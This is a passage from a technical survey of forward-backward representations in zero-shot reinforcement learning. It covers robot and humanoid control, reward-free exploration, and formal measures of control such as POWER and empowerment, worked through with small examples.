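The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. It can therefore represent several separate good actions instead of averaging them. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues also replace the simple networks for F and B with attention networks, the type used in language models. They ran their tests on four datasets with a walker, a quadruped and a robot arm. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover the twelve combinations of dataset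 and robot.

| Method | Full datasets | 100,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 366 | 193 |
| VC-FB | 341 | 211 |
| MC-FB | 368 | 198 |
| HILP | 413 | not tested |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

BREEZE had the highest score in nine of the twelve combinations on the full data, and in eleven on the small datasets. VC-FB's advantage over FB on small datasets was only 9% in these tests, compared with about 50% in Jeen and colleagues' tests. The full-data scores come from the best point in each training run. Picking that point requires knowing the task, so the scores are somewhat optimistic for every method.

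BREEZE's lead on the full data comes partly from its diffusion model, not only from caution. On six of the combinations, BREEZE averaged 495 and FB 429. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a simpler policy but kept the other changes, BREEZE's average fell to 417. The diffusion model also requires more computation to run, because it takes several steps to produce each action.

### Meta Motivo: imitating human motion

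Staying close to the data helps only if the data contain useful behaviour. Random actions rarely produce useful behaviour in a humanoid body, because it has many joints and falls over easily. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) therefore gave their agent recordings of people. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body through 69 motor commands.

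The recordings are 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours in total, of activities such as walking, dancing and greeting. They show how the body moves but not which motor commands would produce the movement, so the agent cannot copy actions from them. Instead, it trains on transitions it collects in the simulator, while an algorithm called FB-CPR encourages its policies to produce movements like those recorded.

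FB-CPR first gives each clip a task vector, the average of B over the clip's states. A second network, the discriminator D(s, z), then learns to tell recorded states from states that the agent visits when it runs the policy for z. Its output is the estimated probability that s came from the recordings. The agent receives an extra reward of

log(D(s, z) / (1 − D(s, z))).

If a state is four times as common in the recordings as in the agent's behaviour for the same z, a well-trained discriminator outputs 0.8, and the extra reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the state is four times as common in the agent's behaviour, the extra reward is −1.39. Once the two match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the extra reward is 0. A separate value network Q predicts the total of these rewards, and the policy maximises

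F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z).

During training, FB-CPR draws z from a mix of the recorded clips, states the agent has visited and the whole sphere. Drawing z only from the sphere lowered performance substantially.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested how well the agent could maximise 45 reward functions, reach 50 target poses and track unseen motions. The best specialist in the table is an ordinary algorithm trained separately on each task. The larger model has 288 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the smaller one.

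| Task | FB | FB-CPR | Larger FB-CPR | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, average return | 24 | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses, success rate | 0% | 48% | 66% | 95% |
| Tracking unseen motions, success rate | 0% | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On average, FB-CPR achieved 61% of the specialist's return on each reward task. But 50 raters who watched videos of both found FB-CPR's movement more human-like in 83% of the reward tasks and the specialist's in 4%. They also judged that the two completed the tasks about equally often. Much of the specialist's extra return thus came from movements that the raters did not see as doing the task better.

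The 39% shortfall is not due to imitation alone, since FB-CPR also had to cover all tasks with one network and without training on any of them. Adding imitation raised the return sixfold over FB, which had only learned to stand up roughly, without staying upright. Imitation alone was not enough, because removing F·z from the policy's objective worsened performance on both reward tasks and tracking.

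The recordings also influence what the agent does when several behaviours would earn a high reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote a reward for running that depends only on reaching a high horizontal speed, in any direction. The agent ran straight forward, probably because people in the recordings mostly run that way. In tests of poses, it reached several standing and crouching poses every time, but never managed to lie on its side or hold a push-up, both of which the specialist always did. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their agent struggles with movements on the ground and other behaviour far from the recordings.

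### BFM-Zero and its successors

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, brought this approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. They trained it in simulation with 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long. The policy maximises

F·z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R,

where Q_D comes from a discriminator, as in Meta Motivo, and Q_R predicts penalties for unsafe behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit. During training, F and the value networks see the full state of the simulated robot. The policy sees only a short history of what the real robot's sensors can measure. The simulator also varies masses and friction at random, so that the policy does not rely on exact physics.

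These precautions reduced performance. A version that trained and ran with full information and fixed physics had an average return of 299 on reward tasks. The version for the real robot averaged 222 in simulation, or 26% less, while its tracking error was only 2.5% higher. Li and colleagues attribute the lower return partly to rewards that few states satisfy, and suspect that the more varied data also make z harder to estimate.

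On the real robot, one model followed dances, held target poses and carried out tasks defined by combined rewards, such as walking backwards with raised arms. After people kicked the robot and pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose. These tests were demonstrations, with no success rates reported. Li and colleagues say that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the motions used in training.

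Later versions let the robot perceive and do more, but still train it to imitate recorded motion. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds depth cameras for uneven ground. The backward function B does not receive the terrain, so a reward has the same z on stairs as on a flat floor, and the policy adapts the movement. The discriminator still learns from 40 recordings made on flat ground. *P-BFM* also adds direct instructions for heading and speed, because without them the robot could drift off course or step in place in front of obstacles. *S-BFM* (2026) adds the robot's position and heading to the representation, and *I-BFM* (2026) adds objects and contacts. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) trains one model for several discount factors and keeps the motion discriminator.

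A trained model may be capable of more than the recordings it learned from show. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) left BFM-Zero's network unchanged and searched in simulation for sequences of task vectors z that would make it cross a hurdle, lift a shutter and walk under it, or open a door while holding a cube. BFM-Zero had never trained with objects. Searching directly over z never lifted the shutter. The search succeeded by choosing useful changes in the joints and calculating which change in z would come closest to producing them. This method is not zero-shot control, because each task needs a long search. But the results suggest that the network can produce some behaviours missing from the recordings, and that the difficulty is finding the task vectors that select them.

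### The pull towards recorded states and actions

Cautious training and imitation both favour recorded behaviour for every reward, but they act on different things. VC-FB and BREEZE compare actions within a single state. The VC-FB penalty is lowest when exp(F·z), scaled to sum to one over the actions, equals the recorded frequency of each action, and this is true for every z. If F·z is the same for all actions, BREEZE's policy before the final selection is simply the recorded behaviour. At its default η of 0.05, an action recorded 10% of the time needs a value 44 higher than one recorded 90% of the time to become equally likely. (These are deductions from the formulas.)

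Neither method directly favours common states. In the fork's random data, A is ten times as common as H, but the steps from S to A and from S to H are equally common, so neither method favours A. If the data came from a controller that mostly went from S to A, both methods would favour A, even for a task with no reward there.

A discriminator does compare the states the agent visits with those in the recordings. Suppose 80% of the recorded time for some z is in A, while the agent's policy for that z spends 50% of its time there. The discriminator adds a reward of log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 in A and log 0.4 ≈ −0.92 on average elsewhere, so the policy shifts towards A even if the task gives A no reward. The shift stops when the proportions match, unless the task's reward favours spending even more time in A.

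Uneven data can also distort how the agent represents the reward. Asadulaev and colleagues trained FB on a ring-shaped environment where some regions had far more recorded states than others. The reward they reconstructed from FB's task vector was smoother than the true reward and biased towards the regions with more data.

All of this works against rarely visited states. It can also look like a preference for control. People in motion recordings spend much of their time upright, and an upright body can start more movements than one lying on the floor. An agent that imitates them will tend to stay upright too, but because that posture is common in the recordings, not because it leaves more options open. With recordings of people sleeping, the same training would favour lying down. (This is a deduction from the training objective.)

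## How the agent collects data before any reward exists

Most of the agents compared so far learn from a fixed dataset that people or other programs collected, so each state's share ρ of the data is set before training starts. In online training, the agent collects its own data and must choose actions without a reward to guide it. Its past behaviour then determines ρ, which affects the F and B it learns. F and B determine the policies it follows next, and so the data it adds. If the early data cover only a narrow range of states, later data may too.

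BFM-Zero (Li et al.) also trains online, but it combines its own experience with a dataset of recorded behaviour. An agent without such recordings needs another way to decide which parts of the environment to explore.

### Random task vectors

Touati and Ollivier collect data with the partly trained policies. The agent draws a random task vector z, follows π_z for an episode and stores every transition. Since z encodes a reward, the agent in effect pursues a different made-up task in each episode. After a few episodes, the algorithm updates F and B, and the process repeats. In the robot-arm test, each cycle consisted of two episodes of 50 steps followed by 40 training updates, and 20% of the actions were random.

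Touati and Ollivier list exploration first among the method's limitations and say that the method "assumes access to a good exploration strategy". Their general recipe uses random task vectors to collect data, but they tested this only on the robot arm and Ms. Pacman. In both mazes, the agent collected its data with uniformly random actions.

Yet under ideal conditions, random task vectors lead the agent towards states that are rare in its data. The argument from here to the end of the fork example is a deduction from the definitions, not a published result. Suppose the representation is exact and has one dimension per state, B satisfies the orthonormality condition E_ρ[BBᵀ] = I, and the agent draws z from N(0, I). The policy π_z is then optimal for the reward r(x) = B(x)·z, whose variance at x is ‖B(x)‖².

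To find ‖B(x)‖², write B as a square matrix with one column per state and multiply each column by √ρ(x). Orthonormality means that the rows of the new matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In a square matrix, the columns must then have the same property, so ρ(x)‖B(x)‖² = 1, and

Var r(x) = 1/ρ(x).

Because the columns are perpendicular, the rewards at different states are also independent, so their distribution is exactly the white-noise prior. Touati and Ollivier's task vectors differ only in length, which does not affect the best policy.

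Suppose the agent can reach any of four states equally quickly and then stay there. It goes to the state with the highest implied reward (the "target" in the table).

| Share of the data | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the implied reward | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| How often it is the target, with random z | 15% | 19% | 24% | 42% |
| How often it is the target, with goals drawn from the data | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

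The rarest state has by far the most variable reward, so its reward is usually the highest of the four when positive and the lowest when negative. Its reward is positive half the time, so it can never be the target in more than half of the draws, however rare it is. As the agent visits it more often, its share of the data grows and it becomes the target less often. Once all four states have equal shares, each is the target in 25% of draws.

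In the last row, the agent instead picks a recorded state x at random and sets z = B(x). The target is then x itself, so the agent heads for common states more often than rare ones. An agent that uses each method half the time would head for the rarest state in about 22% of episodes.

In the fork, random actions take the agent to A in half of all runs and to each of B, C and D in 17%. If the agent represented those data exactly and switched to random task vectors, it would go to A in about 20% of runs and to each of B, C and D in about 27%.

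### Where the argument breaks down

The argument applies only to states already in the data. If the agent has never visited a state, ρ is 0 there, the formula gives no variance, and B(x) is whatever the network happens to output. The agent may also be unable to return to a state it visited only once by accident, because its estimate of F is too poor to lead it back.

A low dimension weakens the effect further. When B has fewer dimensions than there are states, ρ(x)‖B(x)‖² can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its values over all states add up to d. With 50 dimensions and 10,000 states, they average 0.005 instead of 1. Rare states need not get the larger values, either. In the fork, H is the rarest state in the random data, but the best four-dimensional B almost ignores it, so random task vectors give H almost no implied reward. (This is a deduction too.)

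An experiment with a four-legged robot suggests that these limits matter. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) describes training an FB agent online in simulation, with z drawn uniformly from a sphere. The variety of the data stopped growing, performance on test tasks declined, and the robot dragged its feet. Hu and colleagues then added a second value network to encourage natural movement. This largely stopped the dragging but lowered both variety and performance. They suspect this happened because the new network gives high values to standing still.

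With a limited dimension and narrow data, the FB objective does little to determine which policies the agent should learn, and the representation often collapses. This does not contradict the algebra, which assumes that neither condition holds, but it makes the algebra a poor guide to what a real robot will do.

Their method, FB-MEBE, favours rare states explicitly. It fits a model of how densely the recorded states cover each region, q(s), and chooses a goal with probability proportional to

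(q(s) + ε)^(−β),

where β sets how strongly the method favours rare states and ε is a small constant that keeps the formula stable. The agent then runs the policy for z = B(s). Applied directly to the four states in the table, the formula would pick the rarest in about 60% of episodes with β = 0.5 and 85% with β = 1. The preference now comes from the density model and no longer depends on the dimension of B. As the agent reaches new states, they become possible goals themselves, so the boundary of its experience can move outwards.

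Hu and colleagues report that FB-MEBE outperformed other exploration strategies on a range of simulated tasks. The resulting policies also ran on a real four-legged robot without further training. The agent had no motion recordings, which are scarce for four-legged robots, but the preference for natural movement gave it some guidance about how to walk.

### Choosing the task with the most uncertain value

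The agent may have learned all it needs from a few visits to a rare state while its estimates for a more common state are still poor, so the rare state is not always the better one to revisit. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) therefore choose z according to the uncertainty in the agent's predictions.

The agent has five forward networks, F₁ to F₅, with different parameters. Training brings their predictions together where data is plentiful, but the predictions can differ widely elsewhere. All five share one backward network B, because rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged. With separate backward networks, the forward networks could differ even when their predictions were identical, so the difference would not indicate uncertainty.

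In its current state s, the agent draws many task vectors from a sphere. For each z, it takes the action a chosen by π_z, computes the five values F_k(s, a, z)·z, and measures their variance:

(1/5) Σ_k (F_k(s, a, z)·z − F̄(s, a, z)·z)²,

where F̄ is the average of the five networks. It follows the policy with the highest variance for 100 steps and then chooses again.

An agent in the fork might have visited A often but D hardly ever. Its five estimates might be 8.8, 9.0, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.1 for a task that rewards A, with a variance of 0.012, and 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 for a task that rewards D, with a variance of 13.2. The agent pursues the task at D because those estimates vary more, even though they average only 6, compared with 9 for A. If it reaches D and records what happens, later training should bring the five estimates closer together.

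Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks in five simulated domains: a walker, a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a quadruped and a maze. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and evaluated the agents after every 100,000 steps of exploration. In all five domains, the uncertainty-guided agent learned from fewer steps than an FB agent with random task vectors, and its final performance was similar or better. Choosing actions uniformly at random worked poorly in every domain.

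The advantage was smallest on the cheetah, where random task vectors did nearly as well. Armengol Urpí and colleagues call the cheetah an easier case but do not settle on an explanation. The result fits the idea that random tasks can be a reasonable way to explore, at least where the robot does not need precise skills to reach new states.

Their tests also narrowed what the agent had to explore. B received only a few quantities relevant to the tasks, such as the cheetah's forward speed and angular momentum. For the quadruped, B received the body's velocity and uprightness instead of all 78 numbers that describe the robot's state. Someone therefore had to decide in advance which properties future rewards might depend on.

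Another comparison involved random network distillation (RND), which gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. One network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and the bonus is its prediction error, which is usually larger for unfamiliar states. The researchers trained an FB agent offline on an existing RND dataset and used its highest score as a reference line, except for the hopper, which had no such dataset. Because they did not run RND alongside the other methods, the comparison does not establish whether uncertainty-guided exploration collects better data than RND from the same number of steps.

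Choosing a new z every 100 steps worked better than choosing one once per episode, though the difference was large only for the hopper and the maze. Measuring uncertainty by the spread of the vectors F_k, instead of the spread of the values F_k·z, worked about as well. In one maze agent, one measure explained only 18% of the variation in the other.

### What the data must cover

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how much data is enough for every reward in a finite environment, which none of these experiments settles. Its agent first explores without a reward. It then receives any number of reward functions, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must find a near-optimal policy for each from the recorded data alone. It computes each policy separately, which a zero-shot agent is not allowed to do, but both kinds of agent have to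 collect data before they know the task.

The data do not have to cover all states evenly. If no policy can reach a state with probability above one in a million, even a large reward there hardly changes the expected reward the agent can get. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and ignore the rest.

Suppose there are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's policy may fall short of the best return by at most ε. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²). The chance of meeting any ignored state during an episode is at most S × H × δ, and the agent loses at most H when it does. The total loss from ignoring these states is therefore at most SH²δ = ε/2, half the permitted shortfall.

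For every significant state and every action, the data must satisfy

(highest probability under any policy) / (probability in the data) ≤ 2SAH.

The agent needs much more data about a state that some policy can always reach than about one that no policy can reach more than 0.1% of the time.

Random actions can violate this condition badly. Imagine a corridor where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The right 20 actions always lead to the end, but random actions get there in 20 steps only about once in a million attempts. The ratio is over a million, while the condition allows less than 2,000 in this case. In the earlier example with four states, random task vectors would take the agent to every state in at least 15% of episodes, a ratio of at most 7. If the agent drew goals from its data, the ratio for the rarest state would be 100. (These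 comparisons are deductions from the condition.)

Jin and colleagues turn exploration into many ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. For each state and each step, their algorithm creates a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm trains on this reward for N₀ episodes, and the exploration algorithm saves the policies it used. With S states and H steps per episode, this produces S × H × N₀ policies (*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, 2020). The algorithm changes each saved policy to act randomly in its target state, so that the data include every action there. It then picks saved policies at random, runs them and records the results.

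Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the number of exploration episodes this requires is proportional to

H⁵S²A/ε².

Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm preparing for every reward needs a number of episodes proportional to at least S²AH²/ε². This is S times as many as the SAH²/ε² that is enough when a single reward is known in advance. The difference arises because an agent with one known reward only has to estimate the average value of the next state, while an agent preparing for all rewards has to learn the probabilities of up to S possible next states. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the formulas give 4 million episodes for one known reward and 400 million for all rewards, before constant factors.

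These numbers apply to the hardest environments with a given number of states, and they grow without limit in a continuous space. Later work assumes that known features describe each state and action, and that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these features. For this class of environments, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves bounds in which learning without a known reward requires no extra data. This result is consistent with that of Jin and colleagues because its bounds concern the hardest environments in a broader class, which can require just as much data when the reward is known. The paper also tolerates larger errors in directions of the feature space that are hard to reach, since no policy is likely to encounter them.

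*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces the long list of goals with an exploration reward that is larger where the agent's estimates are more uncertain. The algorithm recalculates this reward every episode, so the reward for visiting a place shrinks as the agent learns about it. A fixed reward would keep sending the agent to the same place.

### Why even coverage is not an ordinary reward

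The agent could also collect data with a single policy whose occupancy is evenly spread. Jin and colleagues show that the policy whose occupancy has the highest entropy, a standard measure of evenness, would provide coverage similar to that of their own method. But such a policy is generally optimal for an ordinary reward only if other policies are equally good.

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, demonstrate this with an environment that has one state and two actions. Let p be the probability of the first action, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two actions. The average reward is

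p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂,

which is a straight line in p. Its maximum is at p = 1 if r₁ is larger and at p = 0 if r₂ is larger. If the rewards are equal, every p is equally good. By contrast, the entropy of the actions is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0 at both ends and reaches its maximum, log 2 ≈ 0.69, at p = 1/2. No choice of r₁ and r₂ makes p = 1/2 better than every alternative.

An FB agent trained for every reward can therefore lack the policy that explores best. For this environment, Bagatella and colleagues construct an exact FB representation in which every policy always takes the same action and has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value.

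The agent can still collect balanced data by switching policies. If it draws a new z for each episode, half of the draws favour each action, so the combined data contain both equally often. (This is a deduction from the example.) The original FB recipe relies on this switching.

### Soft FB and general utilities

Bagatella and colleagues want a single policy that can spread its behaviour and, more broadly, an agent that can optimise any differentiable function of its occupancy, which they call a general utility. Ordinary return is the special case where this function is linear. Other examples are the evenness of the occupancy, similarity to a demonstrator's behaviour, and return subject to a limit on how often the agent enters certain states.

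Their method, soft FB, keeps the factorisation of the successor measure into F and B, but adds a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions. The policy becomes

π_z(a | s) ∝ exp(F(s, a, z)·z + expected future entropy bonus).

In the environment with one state, the agent now chooses the first action 73% of the time when the rewards are 1 and 0, and 99% of the time when they are 5 and 0. When the rewards are equal, it chooses each action half the time. The size of the rewards, which makes no difference to an ordinary FB policy, therefore controls how random the behaviour is.

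The algorithm keeps z within a limited range by rescaling it to lie inside a ball of radius 1. At the centre, the policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Policies become less random towards the surface, where they match those of ordinary FB. During training, the algorithm draws z from the whole ball, and a separate network learns to predict the entropy bonus.

With an exact representation of sufficient dimension, soft FB contains every policy π that gives each action a positive probability. To show this, Bagatella and colleagues choose the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s). The expected reward plus the entropy bonus then equals minus a standard measure of the difference between the agent's policy and π, so it reaches its maximum of 0 when the agent follows π. Soft FB doesn't contain policies that never take some actions, but it contains policies arbitrarily close to them that take those actions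 very rarely. For any general utility, it therefore contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one.

The agent has to search for that policy because the theorem gives no formula for it. In the experiments, the agent drew 1,024 task vectors, estimated the occupancy of each vector's policy, and kept the policy with the highest estimated utility. It can estimate occupancy from F·B or from a separate generative model that produces likely future states.

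The quality of this estimate was crucial in a simple test, where the agent chooses a point on a plane in its first step and then stays there. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how widely the points spread. Ordinary FB scored 0.37 with either estimate, while soft FB scored 0.49 with F·B and 0.90 with the generative model. The generative model ranked soft FB's policies almost perfectly. The F·B ranking was almost unrelated to the true one, so the agent could not identify its good exploration policies and got limited use from them.

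On simulated robots and a maze, Bagatella and colleagues measured the entropy of the visited states and, separately, the joint entropy of states and actions. Higher values in the table mean a wider spread, and "best" is the policy selected with the generative model.

| Domain | States, random FB policy | States, best FB | States, best soft FB | States and actions, best FB | States and actions, best soft FB |
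|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| Cheetah | 11.6 | 11.7 | 13.6 | 11.7 | 17.8 |
| Quadruped | 13.8 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Maze | 10.3 | 10.8 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

The gains are large only when the measure includes actions, which soft FB randomises by design. The spread over states improved much less, and in the maze the difference was within the experimental uncertainty. Bagatella and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy might cover a maze well by following a zigzag path. For the walker and the quadruped, searching among ordinary FB policies did no better than picking one at random.

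With z at full length, the added randomness did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Soft FB matched ordinary FB in three domains and did better on the quadruped. However, all of these agents trained on fixed datasets. Bagatella and colleagues did not test soft FB for collecting data, which would require an agent to repeatedly find a policy that spreads widely, run it and retrain on the enlarged dataset.

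## Two measures of how much control a state gives: average optimal value and empowerment

An agent at H in the fork can still choose between B, C and D, while an agent at A has no choices left. To find out whether training makes an agent prefer states like H, one needs a number for this difference. Average optimal value and empowerment both provide such a number, but only average optimal value depends on rewards. (The calculations on the fork and the other small examples in this section are deductions from the definitions, not published results.)

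### Average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start from the average optimal value of a state s:

E over r from the prior, of max over π of Σₓ M_π(s, x) r(x).

Average optimal value takes the maximum over policies inside the average over rewards, so the agent sees each reward before it chooses a policy. If it had to choose before seeing the reward, a policy's average return would be Σₓ M_π(s, x) E[r(x)], which is 0 for every policy when rewards average zero at every state. In that case, any average optimal value above 0 comes entirely from choosing the policy after seeing the reward.

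Suppose the six rewards in the fork are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. From A, the return is always 10r(A), which averages 0. From H, the best return is

r(H) + 9 max(r(B), r(C), r(D)).

The largest of three such rewards averages 0.85, so the average optimal value of H is about 7.6. From S, the best return is

r(S) + max(9r(A), 0.9r(H) + 8.1 max(r(B), r(C), r(D))),

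which averages about 8.6. S is one step further from B, C and D, but the extra option of going to A more than makes up for the delay. With a discount factor of 0.5, it no longer does, and H scores 0.85 against 0.71 for S.

### Estimating it with a trained agent

A forward-backward (FB) agent can estimate a state's average optimal value without acting. It samples many task vectors z, estimates the best return from state s for each one as the maximum of F(s, a, z)·z over actions a, and averages these estimates.

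The sampled vectors z determine the prior. If the representation is exact and orthonormal and z is drawn from N(0, I), the prior is white noise, which gives larger rewards to states that are rare in the data. For the fork's random data, the average optimal value is then 0 at A, 20.7 at H and 20.9 at S. S's lead over H shrinks from 13% to 1% because the extra destination, A, is common in the data, so it tends to have small rewards. Many agents rescale every z to the same length, which multiplies the average at every state by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

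An imperfect network can make the estimate too low or too high. Rewards that B cannot represent have z = 0 and contribute nothing, so the estimate misses any control that matters only for them. But taking the highest of several noisy estimates overestimates the value on average. If A had two actions whose estimates had independent errors with standard deviation 1, A would appear to have an average optimal value of 0.56 instead of 0. States that are rare in the data are likely to have larger errors, so they could appear to give more control than they do.

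### POWER

Turner and colleagues see two problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and it can grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, which they write POWER, corrects both:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s; r) − r(s)],

where V*(s; r) is the best return from s under r. Dividing by γ/(1 − γ), the total weight of all later steps, turns a total into an average per step. That weight is 9 in the fork, so the normally distributed rewards give a POWER of 0 at A, 0.85 at H and 0.95 at S. (Their definition requires bounded rewards, which normal rewards are not, but the averages here are finite.)

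Their own examples use rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the fork, this gives 0.5 at A, 0.75 at H and 0.78 at S. The agent has no control at A, so the 0.5 there is just the average reward. This average is the same for every policy at every state, so subtracting it leaves the benefit of choice, which is 0 at A, 0.25 at H and 0.28 at S.

Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1. Large differences therefore arise where the agent cannot quickly undo a step. For example, the step from S to A lowers POWER by 0.28.

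POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. If A were the only state that ever had a reward, A would have the highest POWER in the fork, even though the agent has no choices there.

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy for every reward. Turner and colleagues also define a version for less capable agents, based on the policy the agent would actually follow. In their example, one route leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Another leads to three, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. The second route has more POWER, but an agent that has not found those actions can do more on the first. An FB agent's estimate is closer to this version because it is based on the policies the network has learned.

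### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how prepared an agent is, without reference to a particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate it in a survey by noting that people would generally rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) had defined it in *Empowerment* as the capacity of a channel, a concept from communication theory. The agent's actions are the message, and what it senses afterwards is the signal received.

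Suppose the agent carries out a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and then senses a state S′. The mutual information I(Aⁿ; S′) is the number of bits that S′ reveals about the sequence. It depends on how the agent picks its actions, since an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. Empowerment is the highest value that any way of picking them can achieve:

max over p(Aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S′).

The maximum describes what the agent could do, not what it does. An agent can have high empowerment and stand still.

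The fork is deterministic, so empowerment there is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. It is 0 bits at A, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at H and, with a two-step horizon, log₂ 4 = 2 bits at S. With a one-step horizon, S has only 1 bit and ranks below H. The horizon thus has a similar effect to the discount factor.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) computes empowerment on an open grid, where the agent can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. The agent can reach any of 61 cells in five steps, so five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the others. Average optimal value should also be higher in similar cells if each reward is a single goal, because the reward for a goal d steps away is discounted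 by a factor of γᵈ.

### How the measures grow with the number of options

In the next table, the agent can go directly to any of n outcomes and stay there. The last three columns give its average optimal value per step under different priors over reward functions. The prior in the last column places a reward of 1 at one of 100 equally likely goals, n of which the agent can reach.

| Outcomes within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Normal rewards | Uniform rewards, 0 to 1 | One goal among 100 |
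|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds exactly one bit of empowerment. The increase in average optimal value depends on the prior. With uniform rewards, 16 outcomes nearly always include one with a reward close to 1, so going from 16 to 100 adds little. With a single goal, every extra outcome adds the same amount. Normally distributed rewards lie in between, and their average optimal value grows roughly as the square root of empowerment when there are many outcomes.

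The measures also respond differently to unreliable actions. Suppose two buttons lead to two different rooms, but each sends the agent to the wrong room 10% of the time. Empowerment falls by nearly half, from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Average optimal value with normally distributed rewards falls by a fifth, from 0.56 to 0.45, because the agent still usually gets the better room.

### Random outcomes

If the agent moves from a state to one of 100 states at random, whatever it does, the first state's empowerment is 0 because the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up. All policies also have the same successor measure, so with rewards that average zero, the average optimal value is 0 too. Both measures correctly show that the agent can't choose among its many possible futures, whereas counting the states it might reach would suggest 6.6 bits of control.

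Average optimal value and empowerment can differ if the agent can react to chance. Suppose the agent sees a coin flip that determines which of two levers leads to room X and which leads to room Y. The agent can always get the room it wants, so its average optimal value is the same as if there were no coin. But under the usual definition of empowerment, which Salge and colleagues call the open-loop form, the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance. Either lever then leads to X half the time, so empowerment is 0. Under the closed-loop form, in which later actions may depend on what the agent has seen, empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings and the closed-loop form to be much harder to compute.

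### Distant outcomes

Suppose an agent is in a corridor that ends in a choice between two rooms, and it will enter one of them k steps from now. If rewards are normally distributed and γ = 0.9, average optimal value falls gradually, from 5.1 at k = 1 to 2.0 at k = 10 and 0.03 at k = 50. Empowerment is 1 bit if its horizon is at least k steps and 0 otherwise. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment has one value for even horizons and another for odd ones, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows.

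Empowerment can miss some of an agent's choices because it looks only at the final state. Suppose the agent passes through state 1 or 2 and then stays in X or Y. In one environment, 1 always leads to X and 2 always leads to Y. In another, the agent can choose each step freely. Both give 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, because the agent ends in X or Y in both. But if the rewards are at 1 and Y, the agent can collect both only in the second environment. Average optimal value reflects this difference. With normally distributed rewards, it is 4.6 in the first environment and 5.1 in the second.

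Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that one can use the whole sequence of states instead of the final state. In this example, empowerment is then 1 bit in the first environment and 2 bits in the second.

### When part of the state does not matter

A reward prior can exclude properties of the world that nobody cares about. Empowerment has no prior, but it depends on what the agent senses, so the choice of sensor can exclude them too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment using a sensor that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

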